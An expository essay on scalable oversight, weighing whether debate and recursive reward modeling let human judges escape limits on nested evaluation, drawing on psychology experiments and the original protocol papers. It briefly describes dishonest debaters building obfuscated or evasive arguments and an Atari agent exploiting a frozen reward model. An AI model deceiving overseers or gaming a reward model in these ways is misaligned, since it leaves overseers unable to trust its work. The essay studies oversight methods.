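# Does judging one step at a time free human overseers from limits on nested evaluation? Debate and recursive reward modeling

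## Nested evaluation and how much of it people can handle

Nested evaluation means judging judgements. Suppose a hospital's computer department plans to move all patient records to a new system over one weekend. A reviewer objects that copying the records takes eighty hours, and there are only sixty between Friday evening and Monday morning. A second reviewer replies that the eighty hours include the archive, which can wait, and that the live records take only twenty. The hospital's director must now decide whether the second reviewer is right that the first reviewer is wrong about the plan. If a third person disputes that the archive can wait, the director will probably need pen and paper to keep track of the argument.

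The same problem arises with artificial intelligence, because people train AI systems largely by judging what the systems produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that human feedback stops working as a signal once the output is too long to read through or requires expertise the judge lacks. Researchers call the search for a way around this problem "scalable oversight". Many of their proposals have AI systems help with the judging, but then somebody has to judge the help. Two proposals from 2018, debate and recursive reward modeling, try to address the worry about nesting by having AI systems do most of the work while the human judges one claim, or one outcome, at a time. Whether this works depends partly on what the human limit is, and psychologists have measured that limit less directly than one might hope.

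### Two kinds of depth

Laying the arguments out as a claim tree gives the director a different view of the problem. The original claim, that the hospital can switch systems in one weekend, is at the top. The subclaims below support it: the copying will finish in time, the wards can work on paper until Monday, and the technicians can restore the old system if the new one fails. Each subclaim has subclaims of its own. For example, the copying will finish in time because the live records take twenty hours to copy and the archive can wait. The twenty-hour figure comes from a test run in which a tenth of the live records took two hours, which anyone can check against the log.

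A leaf is a claim at the bottom of the tree, simple enough for a human to judge directly. A path is one line through the tree from the original claim to a leaf. The path just described runs from the weekend through the copying and the twenty hours to the log. Someone who opens the log and confirms the two hours, without examining the rest of the argument, has made a local judgement. A local judgement can be about a single claim, a single inference (if a tenth takes two hours, the whole takes twenty) or a single outcome.

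Protocol depth is the number of levels of decomposition, or of trained assistants, between the original question and the most basic judgement. It is three on the path above. Cognitive depth is the number of nested levels a person must keep in mind at once to reach one verdict. It is one for the person with the log and at least three for the director, who takes the dispute as it arrived and must keep in mind the plan, the objection, and the objection to the objection. The disagreement over debate and recursive reward modeling comes down to whether protocol depth can grow while cognitive depth stays fixed.

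Nothing about human psychology rules out escaping the limit on nested evaluation by judging one step at a time. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, a theoretical article on the limits of human thought, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) distinguish the number of steps in a task from the load it imposes at any one moment. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is hard. The load rises when steps are nested, so that a person cannot finish one before starting the next. A protocol would escape the limit if it turned nested evaluations into steps that a person could finish one at a time, but not if it showed the person a single step whose meaning depended on four others, because that would only hide the nesting.

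### How far people can nest

The best-known figures come from research on mindreading, the psychologists' word for working out what other people think and want. In 1998 Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall gave 77 people five short stories and then asked questions in which one character's state of mind sat inside another's, and that one inside a third's. Errors stayed level or crept upward until the fifth level and then rose steeply, according to the account that van Duijn (2016), in *The lazy mindreader*, gives of the test. Questions about plain facts in the stories, with a growing number of details to check, produced no such jump, so poor memory alone does not explain it. People also differed a good deal in where they gave out. (Many researchers add the participant's own belief to the chain and call the same point the sixth level. The counts here leave the participant out.)

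In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) found faults in an updated set of the test's questions. Of the 50 questions on mental states, 13 were not really chains. One of these, supposedly four levels deep, was three separate statements of no more than two levels each. Another seven questions could not be answered from the story. O'Grady and colleagues therefore wrote four new stories, each with seven levels of nesting, and filmed every story twice, once with actors and once with a narrator. They filmed the questions in the same two ways. The 66 students had to pick which of two clips fitted the story, and could replay both clips as often as they liked. They got about 90% right, with almost no difference between one level and seven, although their confidence fell as the levels rose.

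More natural materials helped, but not consistently. When stories were narrated, students did worse on questions about nested mental states than on control questions about equally nested facts, such as who owns what, but this gap disappeared when the stories were acted. Students also needed more replays at higher levels of nesting, except when actors performed a question about mental states. However, an acted story followed by a narrated question was the hardest combination. O'Grady and colleagues are tentative about the advantage of natural presentation.

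Later work has cast doubt on their main result, that people can handle seven levels with little strain. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, noticed that people can often answer such questions correctly without following the whole chain. They took a nine-level true-or-false item from an earlier study and wrote out the sixteen shorter chains made by dropping levels from one end or the other. Fourteen of the sixteen give the same answer as the full chain. They estimate that similar problems affect more than half the questions in that study and in O'Grady and colleagues' own.

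So Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which a reader who stops short of the full number of levels usually reaches a different answer. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house while members of the family come and go, and the question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. The story stayed on the screen, and participants chose among seven answers, so guessing would give about 14% correct. On five-level questions, participants got 80% right for the older stories but 17% for the new ones. A second group, who saw only the new stories, got 15% right. The researchers then offered another group £10 for a perfect score, told them to take their time and use pen and paper, and took them through the first four levels before the fifth. This group got 45% of the five-level questions right. Even with this help, the first two levels were the only ones at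 which a majority got both stories right.

The new stories have more characters than the old ones, and one is much longer, which may explain part of the drop. Wilson and colleagues concede that adults did worse at level two than expected, given that many children of five or six pass simpler tests at that level. Still, their figures are probably the better guide for oversight. A shortcut that usually works is fine in everyday life, but an overseer facing a capable system that could gain from a mistake has to worry about the cases where the shortcut fails, because the system would pick those.

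Wilson and colleagues also give a formula that makes the difficulty less mysterious. Let $A$ be the number of people in a scene, $L$ the number of things each might believe, and $R$ the level of nesting. The number of possible states of mind to tell apart is then

$$AL(AL-L)^{R-1}.$$

For two children playing hide-and-seek between two hiding places, the total is 4 at the first level and 64 at the fifth. Each further level multiplies the total by $L(A-1)$, which is two in this game and four if a third child joins. With three people, two possible beliefs and nine levels, the total reaches 393,216. People don't work through such a list, and the formula doesn't model how they think, but it does show why each level adds more difficulty than the last.

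In other fields the usual depth is lower still. Wilson and colleagues cite Karlsson's 2007 study of large collections of text, where clauses were nested at most two deep in speech and three deep in writing, and rarely more than one deep. They also cite work by Camerer and others on level-k reasoning in game theory. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. In the standard experiment, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best reply is 33. If the others expect this and choose 33, the best reply is 22. Most people choose between 20 and 35, which corresponds to one or two steps of reasoning. Groups reach a level of four or five when the experimenters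 pick people with strong analytic skills or pay them well.

The reasoning in that game leads to zero if carried on for ever, and people do drift towards zero over repeated rounds. Wilson and colleagues call this iterative bootstrapping, because the result of shallow reasoning in one round becomes the starting point for shallow reasoning in the next. The group ends up where ten levels of reasoning would have taken it, although no player thinks ten levels deep. This example strongly supports one-step judging, but it depends on the players seeing the result of each round and so finding out how far off they were.

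Halford and colleagues approach the limit differently, measuring a task's complexity by the number of interacting variables a person must represent in parallel at the hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available. If the choice of restaurant depends only on money, there are two variables, money and the choice itself. If an important occasion justifies a more expensive restaurant, but mainly for people who have money, there are three, and nobody can work out the effect of one without considering the others. If hunger also makes people spend more, unless they are very poor, there are four. In their 1998 article, Halford and colleagues put the limit, a soft one, at about one relation among four variables.

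*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports a later test of this on 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science. The participants, who all had experience with such data, had to match a verbal description to a bar chart. *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"* (Raemon, 2019) reproduces part of the method. A description might state that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, and so on through further variables with two values each. The experimenters kept the amount of text and the number of bars as constant as they could, comparing two small problems with one larger one on the same eight bars. Accuracy and speed fell markedly between three interacting variables and four, and with five variables the participants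 did no better than chance. They could see all the information they needed throughout, so they had not simply forgotten it.

How people fail matters as much as how many variables they can handle. In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the experiment, Halford quotes a participant for whom "everything fell apart" at four variables. He thought it more serious that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave out some factors, and make a wrong decision. A supervisor who simplifies a question without noticing has no warning to start again, unlike one who loses track completely.

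None of these experiments directly measures how well people evaluate evaluators. A participant who works out what Mary believes about Mum's belief does not have to decide whether Mary is right. A participant who matches a sentence to a chart does judge correctness, but not the correctness of somebody else's verdict. The numbers also cannot be converted into one another, since four variables in one relation are not four levels of nesting, and two steps of strategic reasoning are not two levels of critique. The experiments all indicate that depth is difficult and that a handful of levels is a lot for unaided thought, but they do not show how many critiques of critiques a person can follow.

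### A direct test with critiques of critiques

The 2025 study by Wen and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test, and its result points the other way. AI researchers commonly assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wen and colleagues reasoned that, since a critique also has to be produced, checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and that the same should hold at each further level of critique. For example, a mathematical proof may be hard to review from scratch, but a critique of it has already picked out the steps that matter.

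Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced in labelling data for AI, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 for each of five subjects. At the lowest stage, participants answered the question and wrote out their reasoning. At the first order of critique, participants saw the question and two such answers, compared them, and gave an answer of their own. At the second order, participants also saw two critiques of those answers, and at the third order, they also saw two second-order critiques. At every stage, the researchers scored the final answer to the original question. In a further experiment, AI models wrote the answers and critiques and people judged only the last layer, on questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

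| Material (percentage correct) | Own answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, human work | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics, human work | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading, human work | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Figure reasoning, human work | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service examination, human work | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |
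| Mathematics, smaller AI model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger AI model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller AI model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger AI model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged other people's work, the task seemed to get easier at higher orders. Accuracy rose at every order the study tried, and the time per question mostly fell. In Chinese reading, the time fell from about 18 minutes for an answer to about 10 for a critique of a critique. In mathematics, it rose by a minute at the second order and dropped back at the third. On a five-point scale, confidence in English rose from 3.1 for an answer to 3.8 at the third order, and confidence did not fall from one order to the next in any subject.

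Some of the improvement comes from extra labour. A single critique of a critique rests on two answers and two earlier critiques, so it uses about five people's work. Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took the same amount of work. In mathematics, the critique of a critique scored 90.6%, against 86.6% for the best vote. In the other four subjects its margin was at most 1.6 points, equivalent to one question out of 64, and in Chinese reading it was zero. Third-order critiques did better on this comparison, with a margin of about 4 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. The participants also did more than tally earlier answers. Simply following the majority of all earlier answers would have scored 81.3% in mathematics at the second order, nine points below the people who read the arguments.

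With AI-written material, accuracy is lower at the third order than at the second in three of the four settings, and in the fourth it dips at the second order. Wen and colleagues write that people were consistently more accurate than the AI at the previous stage, but in two of their own comparisons people were slightly less accurate. These differences amount to a handful of questions, so it would be rash to infer a limit from them. Confidence did not reliably fall when accuracy did. On English with the smaller model, it rose slightly at the third order while accuracy fell by three points. O'Grady and colleagues had found the reverse, with confidence falling while accuracy held. Neither study gives much reason to trust overseers' own sense of when a task is too hard for them.

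Most people lose track of nested beliefs well before the fifth level, yet three orders of critique can be easier to judge than one. The likeliest explanation is that a higher-order critique doesn't necessarily require deeper nested thinking. A third-order judge in this study has the examination question and six pieces of worked reasoning about it. The judge can forget who was criticising whom, find the line of reasoning that holds up, and choose an answer, and so may be thinking at only one level. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that each layer organises the material for the next, that attention moves from details to principles, and that people are better at comparing two things than at marking one in isolation.

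This result is evidence against a fixed limit on how many levels of evaluation people can handle. The limit applies to how much a person must hold in mind at once, and good materials can reduce that even as the number of layers grows. The result is encouraging for debate and recursive reward modeling, but the judges in the study saw the question and every layer beneath them, so they were not making local judgements. Both proposals depend on people judging well when they see one piece of the tree and little else. In addition, no one in the experiment had a reason to write a misleading critique, and the questions had known answers of the kind a graduate could work out in twenty minutes.

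Wen and colleagues also let AI models take every role, and in one test, extra layers of review added almost nothing when the layer below agreed on a mistake. They gave Qwen2.5 14B pairs of inputs to critique and recorded how often it then answered correctly. When both inputs were correct, it did so at least 97% of the time at every order. When both were wrong, it recovered the right answer in 1.1% of cases at the first order, 1.6% at the second and 1.3% at the third. Qwen2.5 14B is a small model by 2026 standards, and humans may be more independent.

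### The argument in four premises

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human picks the winner. Each side gains by attacking the weakest point in the other's case, so the debate follows one path down the claim tree until it reaches a claim the human can judge.

In recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in the same year, a human trains an AI agent by evaluating the outcomes it produces. Agents trained earlier on narrower evaluation tasks help with this. Humans trained those helpers in the same way, using simpler helpers where needed. At every stage, the human evaluates one outcome.

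The claim that these procedures free the human from the limit on nesting rests on four premises:

1. The human faces one claim or one outcome at a time.
2. The human can judge it without representing the levels above and below it.
3. Something other than the human's attention vouches for whatever goes unchecked.
4. The local verdicts, once the protocol combines them, give the right answer at the top.

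Anyone can confirm the first premise by reading the rules of the procedure and looking at what the human is given to judge. The second premise depends on psychology. Halford and colleagues describe two ways in which people cope with a problem that is too complex to take in whole. They can use segmentation, which means cutting the problem into parts and working through them one after another, or conceptual chunking, which means packing several variables into one unit and treating it as a single thing. A person who thinks in chunks loses sight of the relations inside them. For example, "The archive can wait" is a chunk. The director can reason with it, but as long as it stays packed, the director cannot see that it depends on no clinic needing old X-rays on Monday.

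Segmentation doesn't have this drawback, but somebody has to decide how to divide the task. Halford and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. Each step is trivial, but people find the problem maddening because they must relate several parts of the sentence to each other before they can tell what the steps are. The strain is greatest during this planning. Debate and recursive reward modeling leave the planning to the AI systems, which is a good reason to expect the human's load to fall. But it also means that the systems under supervision choose which piece the human sees and how much context comes with it.

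The third premise is about trust in sub-judgements, which are the verdicts on subclaims, or the assistants' evaluations, on which higher verdicts rely. The human never sees most of the sub-judgements in a deep tree. If the director checks only the log of the test run, nobody with authority has checked whether the wards can work on paper. In debate, the director can still believe this claim because an opponent who knew better would have attacked it. In recursive reward modeling, the director can believe it because the assistant that approved it learned to evaluate such things under human supervision. These are very different grounds for trust, and neither depends on how many levels a person can keep in mind.

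The fourth premise needs an aggregation rule, which turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. For the hospital, the rule is that every subclaim must be true, since one failure is enough to make the weekend plan fail. Even if each subclaim is judged correctly, the overall answer can be wrong if the tree leaves something out. For example, the technicians may be able to finish the copying in time, and they may be able to bring back the old system, but they can't do both if the same two people have to do all the work on Sunday night.

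The first two premises, if true, establish only that cognitive depth stays low. Both would hold for a procedure that showed the director one leaf at random and approved the plan whenever that leaf was true. The third and fourth premises have to establish that the answer at the top is worth believing. So a critic can accept that each verdict takes no more than a moment's thought and still reject the conclusion. A defender doesn't need to show that people are good at nesting, because the worse they are at it, the stronger the reason to want a procedure that never requires it.

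## What the human judges in debate

Whether the human in a debate judges one claim at a time depends on the version of the game. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic version. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the question, answers and statements, then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on the other. The debates are used to train the agents. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

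The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth, because an equally capable opponent would expose anything else. They treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings but not in others.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a game its authors played informally, in which two human debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge can't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle she has drawn is its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent further details that fit the rest of the picture, and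 Alice needs to find only one that doesn't. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

The full reason for an answer is the whole claim tree, which may be far too large to show anyone. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but that path is evidence about the answer because two strong opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, and an amateur can't evaluate professional moves. But an amateur can count the score at the end, and the result of a game between two strong players is evidence about which of them played better.

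### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues' clearest example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. There are 25 below 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She must then say how many of her primes are in each half of the range. Bob points to the half where her count is wrong, she splits that half in two, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her count for the lower part | Her count for the upper part | True counts |
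|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 (1–50) | 11 (51–100) | 15 and 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 7 (51–75) | 4 (76–100) | 6 and 4 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 3 (51–63) | 4 (64–75) | 3 and 3 |
| 64–75 | 4 | 1 (64–69) | 3 (70–75) | 1 and 2 |
| 70–75 | 3 | 1 (70–72) | 2 (73–75) | 1 and 1 |
| 73–75 | 2 | 1 (73–74) | 1 (75) | 1 and 0 |

Bob points to 75, and Alice is left claiming that 75 is prime. It is three times 25, so she loses.

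In each round, the judge adds two numbers and compares the sum with Alice's total. At the end, the judge checks one number. Alice can't switch to true counts partway through, because the true counts for the first two halves, 15 and 10, don't add up to 26. Whichever half she adds the extra prime to, Bob would challenge that half. If she had said 25 at the start, she could have given true counts in every round, and her final claim about a single number would have been true whichever counts Bob challenged.

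Between rounds, the judge can forget everything except the disputed range and Alice's count for it. Protocol depth is six here and would be twenty for a limit of one million, but cognitive depth would stay at one. A calculator could do the additions, leaving the human to answer one question about one number.

Alice's argument has a hundred leaves, one for each number, and only one leaf is false. A judge who picked a leaf at random would have a one in a hundred chance of catching her. Bob catches her every time if he knows the true counts. Catching her therefore depends mostly on choosing the right leaf, which Bob does without the human's help.

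The judge also learns little about the total. The judge hasn't learned that there are 25 primes or, strictly speaking, even that 26 is wrong. Alice would have lost in the same way if she had given the correct total of 25 but split it into 16 and 9. The judge finds one false statement, and under the rules Alice loses for it. This is enough for training, because to win, an agent has to be right at every level, including the top.

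### Making long arguments shallow

Halving also works on arguments that seem to have no branches because each step depends on the one before. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the opening balance of an account but disagree about the closing balance, 1,024 transactions later. Alice states the balance halfway through. If Bob accepts her figure, the mistake must be in the second half. If he rejects it, they turn to the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch is half as long, and they still agree on the balance at its start and disagree on the balance at its end.

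After ten rounds, the disputed stretch is one transaction long. The debaters agree that the balance was £3,200 and that someone deposited £150, and Alice says that this made £3,400. The judge can check that sum without having seen the other 1,023 transactions. Arranging the argument's 1,024 steps as a tree makes it only ten levels deep.

Irving and colleagues describe the general method as stating the conclusion of the first half of an argument and then choosing which half to discuss in detail. They apply it to computer simulations, where Alice gives the state of the simulated world at the end and at the midpoint. This works only if the simulation has no random steps and its state at the midpoint is short enough to write down. An account balance is short enough because it is one number, but the midpoint of a legal argument could take pages, which the judge would have to understand.

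### The comparison with complexity theory

To find out how much a debate could help a judge of limited ability, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, $H$, that answers yes or no. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

With no debaters at all, $H$ can answer the questions in the class called P, which are those that a fast algorithm can solve unaided. If Alice may offer one piece of support, $x$, the judge can also deal with questions in the class NP, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Letting Bob reply takes the judge further still. A full debate corresponds to the formula

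$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The formula means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and then answer each of Bob's replies, so that the judge says yes in the end whatever Bob says. In the prime debate, $x_0$ is Alice's first pair of counts, $x_1$ is Bob's choice of a half, and $x_2$ is her next pair of counts. The formula is true if her total is 25. If her total is 26, Bob has a winning reply to everything she can say, so the formula is false.

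Irving and colleagues use a standard result to show that debates of this kind can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if the debaters play optimally over a polynomial number of statements. One example is counting all the primes with up to 100 binary digits. A computer checking the numbers one by one would need to store little more than the current number and a running count, but it would have to check about $10^{30}$ numbers, while a debate needs only about a hundred rounds. Finding perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE.

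The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the larger prime debate, for example, Alice has to know how many primes there are among $10^{30}$ numbers, and Bob has to know which half she got wrong. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. With ordinary limits, a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

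The theorem is also weaker support for one-step judging than it seems, because $H$ receives every statement in the debate. Given enough time, an algorithm can read a hundred statements and track which one answers which. The theorem limits the judge's running time but not cognitive depth, so a debate could meet its conditions and still be too nested for a person to follow.

### Choosing a vacation

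Irving and colleagues introduce the game with a debate in ordinary language, where the judge's task is very different. Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

The judge probably favours Bali after Bob's opening answer, Alaska after Alice's objection, and Bali again after Bob's reply. At each point, the judge may feel ready to decide. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when an agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready.

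By then, the judge has to decide whether the expedited service defeats the passport objection, which would otherwise rule out the destination that beats Alaska. That is four levels, one more than the hospital director faced. If Alice now says that the passport office has suspended its expedited service, there are five. Each statement is easy to understand by itself, but the judge also has to track how the statements bear on each other, which gets harder as the debate goes on. In the prime debate, the judge could forget the earlier rounds without losing anything, but here the judge has to remember the passport objection to understand why two weeks mattered.

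Irving and colleagues saw this problem. They imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle any problem in PSPACE, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then counting the score. But they suspect that people would find this way of judging less natural and might judge less well.

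Early trials with human debaters gave the worry some support. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes free-text debates in which judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand a question and then asked one of their own. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reach reliable verdicts. These trials are only suggestive, because they didn't measure nesting and evasive debaters probably caused much of the trouble.

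### Judging a transcript and judging a final claim

Barnes and colleagues responded with a recursive format, in which each round is about one claim and one objection to it. The debaters support their positions with a few short subclaims and object to each other's. One of the disputed objections then becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this by counting the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are nine, and the honest one says eight. The next round is about whether there are five or four up to 10, and the last is about whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge rules on that last claim but may look back at earlier rounds to understand what it means.

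The vacation debate could run the same way. Suppose the flight to Bali leaves in five weeks. Once Bob challenges Alice's objection, the round is about whether the passport will arrive within five weeks. The judge decides it will, so Bob wins, and the judge doesn't need to remember the earlier mention of Alaska.

The drawback is that Alice can't go on to argue that it will rain in Bali. The original game has the same restriction. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have admitted that Bali is better than Alaska. Since an agent can pursue only one line of argument, a capable Alice picks her best one, and her choice of the passport is evidence that she had no better objection to Bali. If Alice is less capable, the judge may be right about the passport and still choose the wrong vacation.

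The first premise is true of structured recursive debate, where the rules narrow the dispute to one final claim and the human judges only whether that claim is true. It is not true of free-form debate, even if the debaters make the same statements, because the human has to read a transcript and decide who argued better.

People often confuse the two. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, describes debaters moving to simpler and simpler disputes until they reach a claim the human can judge directly. It then gives the vacation debate as its example. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman warns that people in AI safety use "debate" for several different things.

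Both meanings are still in use. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the debaters present arguments to a judge, who decides which answer or claim is correct. In a formal protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines, the verifier rules only on the claim in dispute. The verifier in such protocols is typically an algorithm that runs the procedure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that it needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. A proof about this kind of debate therefore gives little reason to expect people to judge transcripts well. People who judge transcripts poorly may still be able to judge a single claim.

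### How little the judge has to understand

In a more practical example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine training an AI system to write large changes to a piece of software. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder points to the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the software uses a different version of the library from the one documented. The human can look up the version number and name the winner without reading the code.

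This exchange has as many twists as the vacation debate, but the judge has as little to check as in the prime debate, largely because of the rule that the last claim decides the matter. If a different version of the library still returned the right value for that input, the code would be fine. The coder should then have said that the version made no difference, and the debate would have continued. The judge can stop at the version number only because the coder had the chance to say this and didn't.

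Many people find it odd that a judge could settle a question without understanding the answer. Marius Hobbhahn explored this worry in *The limits of AI safety via debate* by imagining that he went back to 1800 and tried to convince somebody that he had played the video game Fortnite that morning. He thought he would first have to teach the judge about electricity, computers and the internet, while his opponent would need to cast doubt on only one of them.

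The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the judge is not supposed to understand the whole argument. A tree that justified the claim using only things a person in 1800 could check might have $2^{1000}$ nodes, but the debate follows just one path through it. That path might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which the judge can test. The judge still won't know how a computer works, but will have seen an opponent with every reason to attack the weakest part of the argument choose the part about electricity and fail to refute it.

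Hobbhahn also asked why the opponent couldn't lose on electricity and then demand proof of the internet. Shah said the judge should award the debate to the other side as soon as the opponent changes the subject. The judge couldn't explain why the internet exists, but the opponent's decision to attack electricity instead suggests that the judge would have found the case for the internet even more convincing. Hobbhahn accepted this and withdrew most of his original objections.

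In a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah described what the judge does need to be able to do. At a leaf, the judge must be able to verify the claim directly. Higher in the tree, the judge must be able to verify that an answer is right, assuming the answers below it are right, and must never approve a wrong answer when those below it are correct. In the prime debate, these two abilities are testing 75 and adding 15 to 11. It is much less safe to assume that the judge has the second ability when the subclaims are about passports or software.

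According to Demski's essay, debate can reach the problems in PSPACE only if the judge also accepts the debaters' claims about large computations until somebody refutes them. Demski finds this a strange way for a human judge to behave. Suppose Alice truthfully says that there are 25 primes up to 100, and Bob keeps challenging parts of her count until they reach the number 73. The judge now knows that 73 is prime and that seven sums are correct, but someone who believed only what the debate had demonstrated would still be unsure of the total. Demski's own version of debate lets the judge assess each claim on its merits, but in theory it reaches only the problems in NP, where the judge can check the whole answer.

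Hobbhahn's remaining doubt was about a case in which modern physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. A dishonest debater can argue from the physics that the judge already believes, while the honest one has to defend a theory that sounds absurd. Shah agreed that a short debate would favor the liar, but he thought that with more rounds the honest debater could point out one inconsistency after another in the accepted physics and introduce the new theory gradually. This persuaded Hobbhahn that lies are easier to refute than he had thought, and the two agreed that whether debate works depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

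## What the human judges in recursive reward modeling

In recursive reward modeling, the human judges a whole piece of work, such as a plan, a program or a novel, with help from AI agents the human trained earlier. Debate, by contrast, narrows a dispute until the human has only a small claim to settle.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds recursive reward modeling on ordinary reward modeling. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to write appointment letters. A clerk reads two letters at a time and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what the clerk would prefer. The agent then writes many more letters, the reward model scores each one, and the agent learns to write letters that score higher.

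The clerk judges only outcomes. If a letter is confusing, the clerk doesn't have to work out which of the agent's choices made it so. Even before any recursion, the clerk sees only a fraction of the letters. The reward model scores the rest by predicting the clerk's judgment, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games, where researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. The human therefore has to keep judging new outcomes as training goes on.

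Recursive reward modeling works only if the human can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Leike and colleagues assume, as is common, that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing one. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they expect the assumption to hold again if the human also asks for an explanation.

### Training each agent with the help of the last

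Some outcomes are too hard for a person to judge alone, such as machine code, folded proteins, and the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. For these, Leike and colleagues propose training a series of agents. The human trains the first agent, $A_1$, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. Each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps the human evaluate the work of the next agent, $A_k$. It might look up background information, summarise a mass of data, solve a small problem the human has set aside, or explain what is going on inside $A_k$. For the series to continue, each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate.

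Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company where managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. The human has a role at every level of the company, teaching the employees to do their jobs, teaching the managers to evaluate them, and giving the chief executive instructions. In this 2018 proposal, the human gives the verdicts at every level, and the assistants only help. Later descriptions sometimes leave out the human's role at each level. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a hierarchy of reward models, each supervised by the one above it, with human judgement as the ultimate basis.

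### A novel on three levels

The main example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel properly means reading it, which is slow and expensive, so a second agent helps by summarising the plot and character development, checking the spelling and grammar, and assessing how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these tasks, though few could write the novel. Leike and colleagues describe only these two levels, but a simpler level could be added below them.

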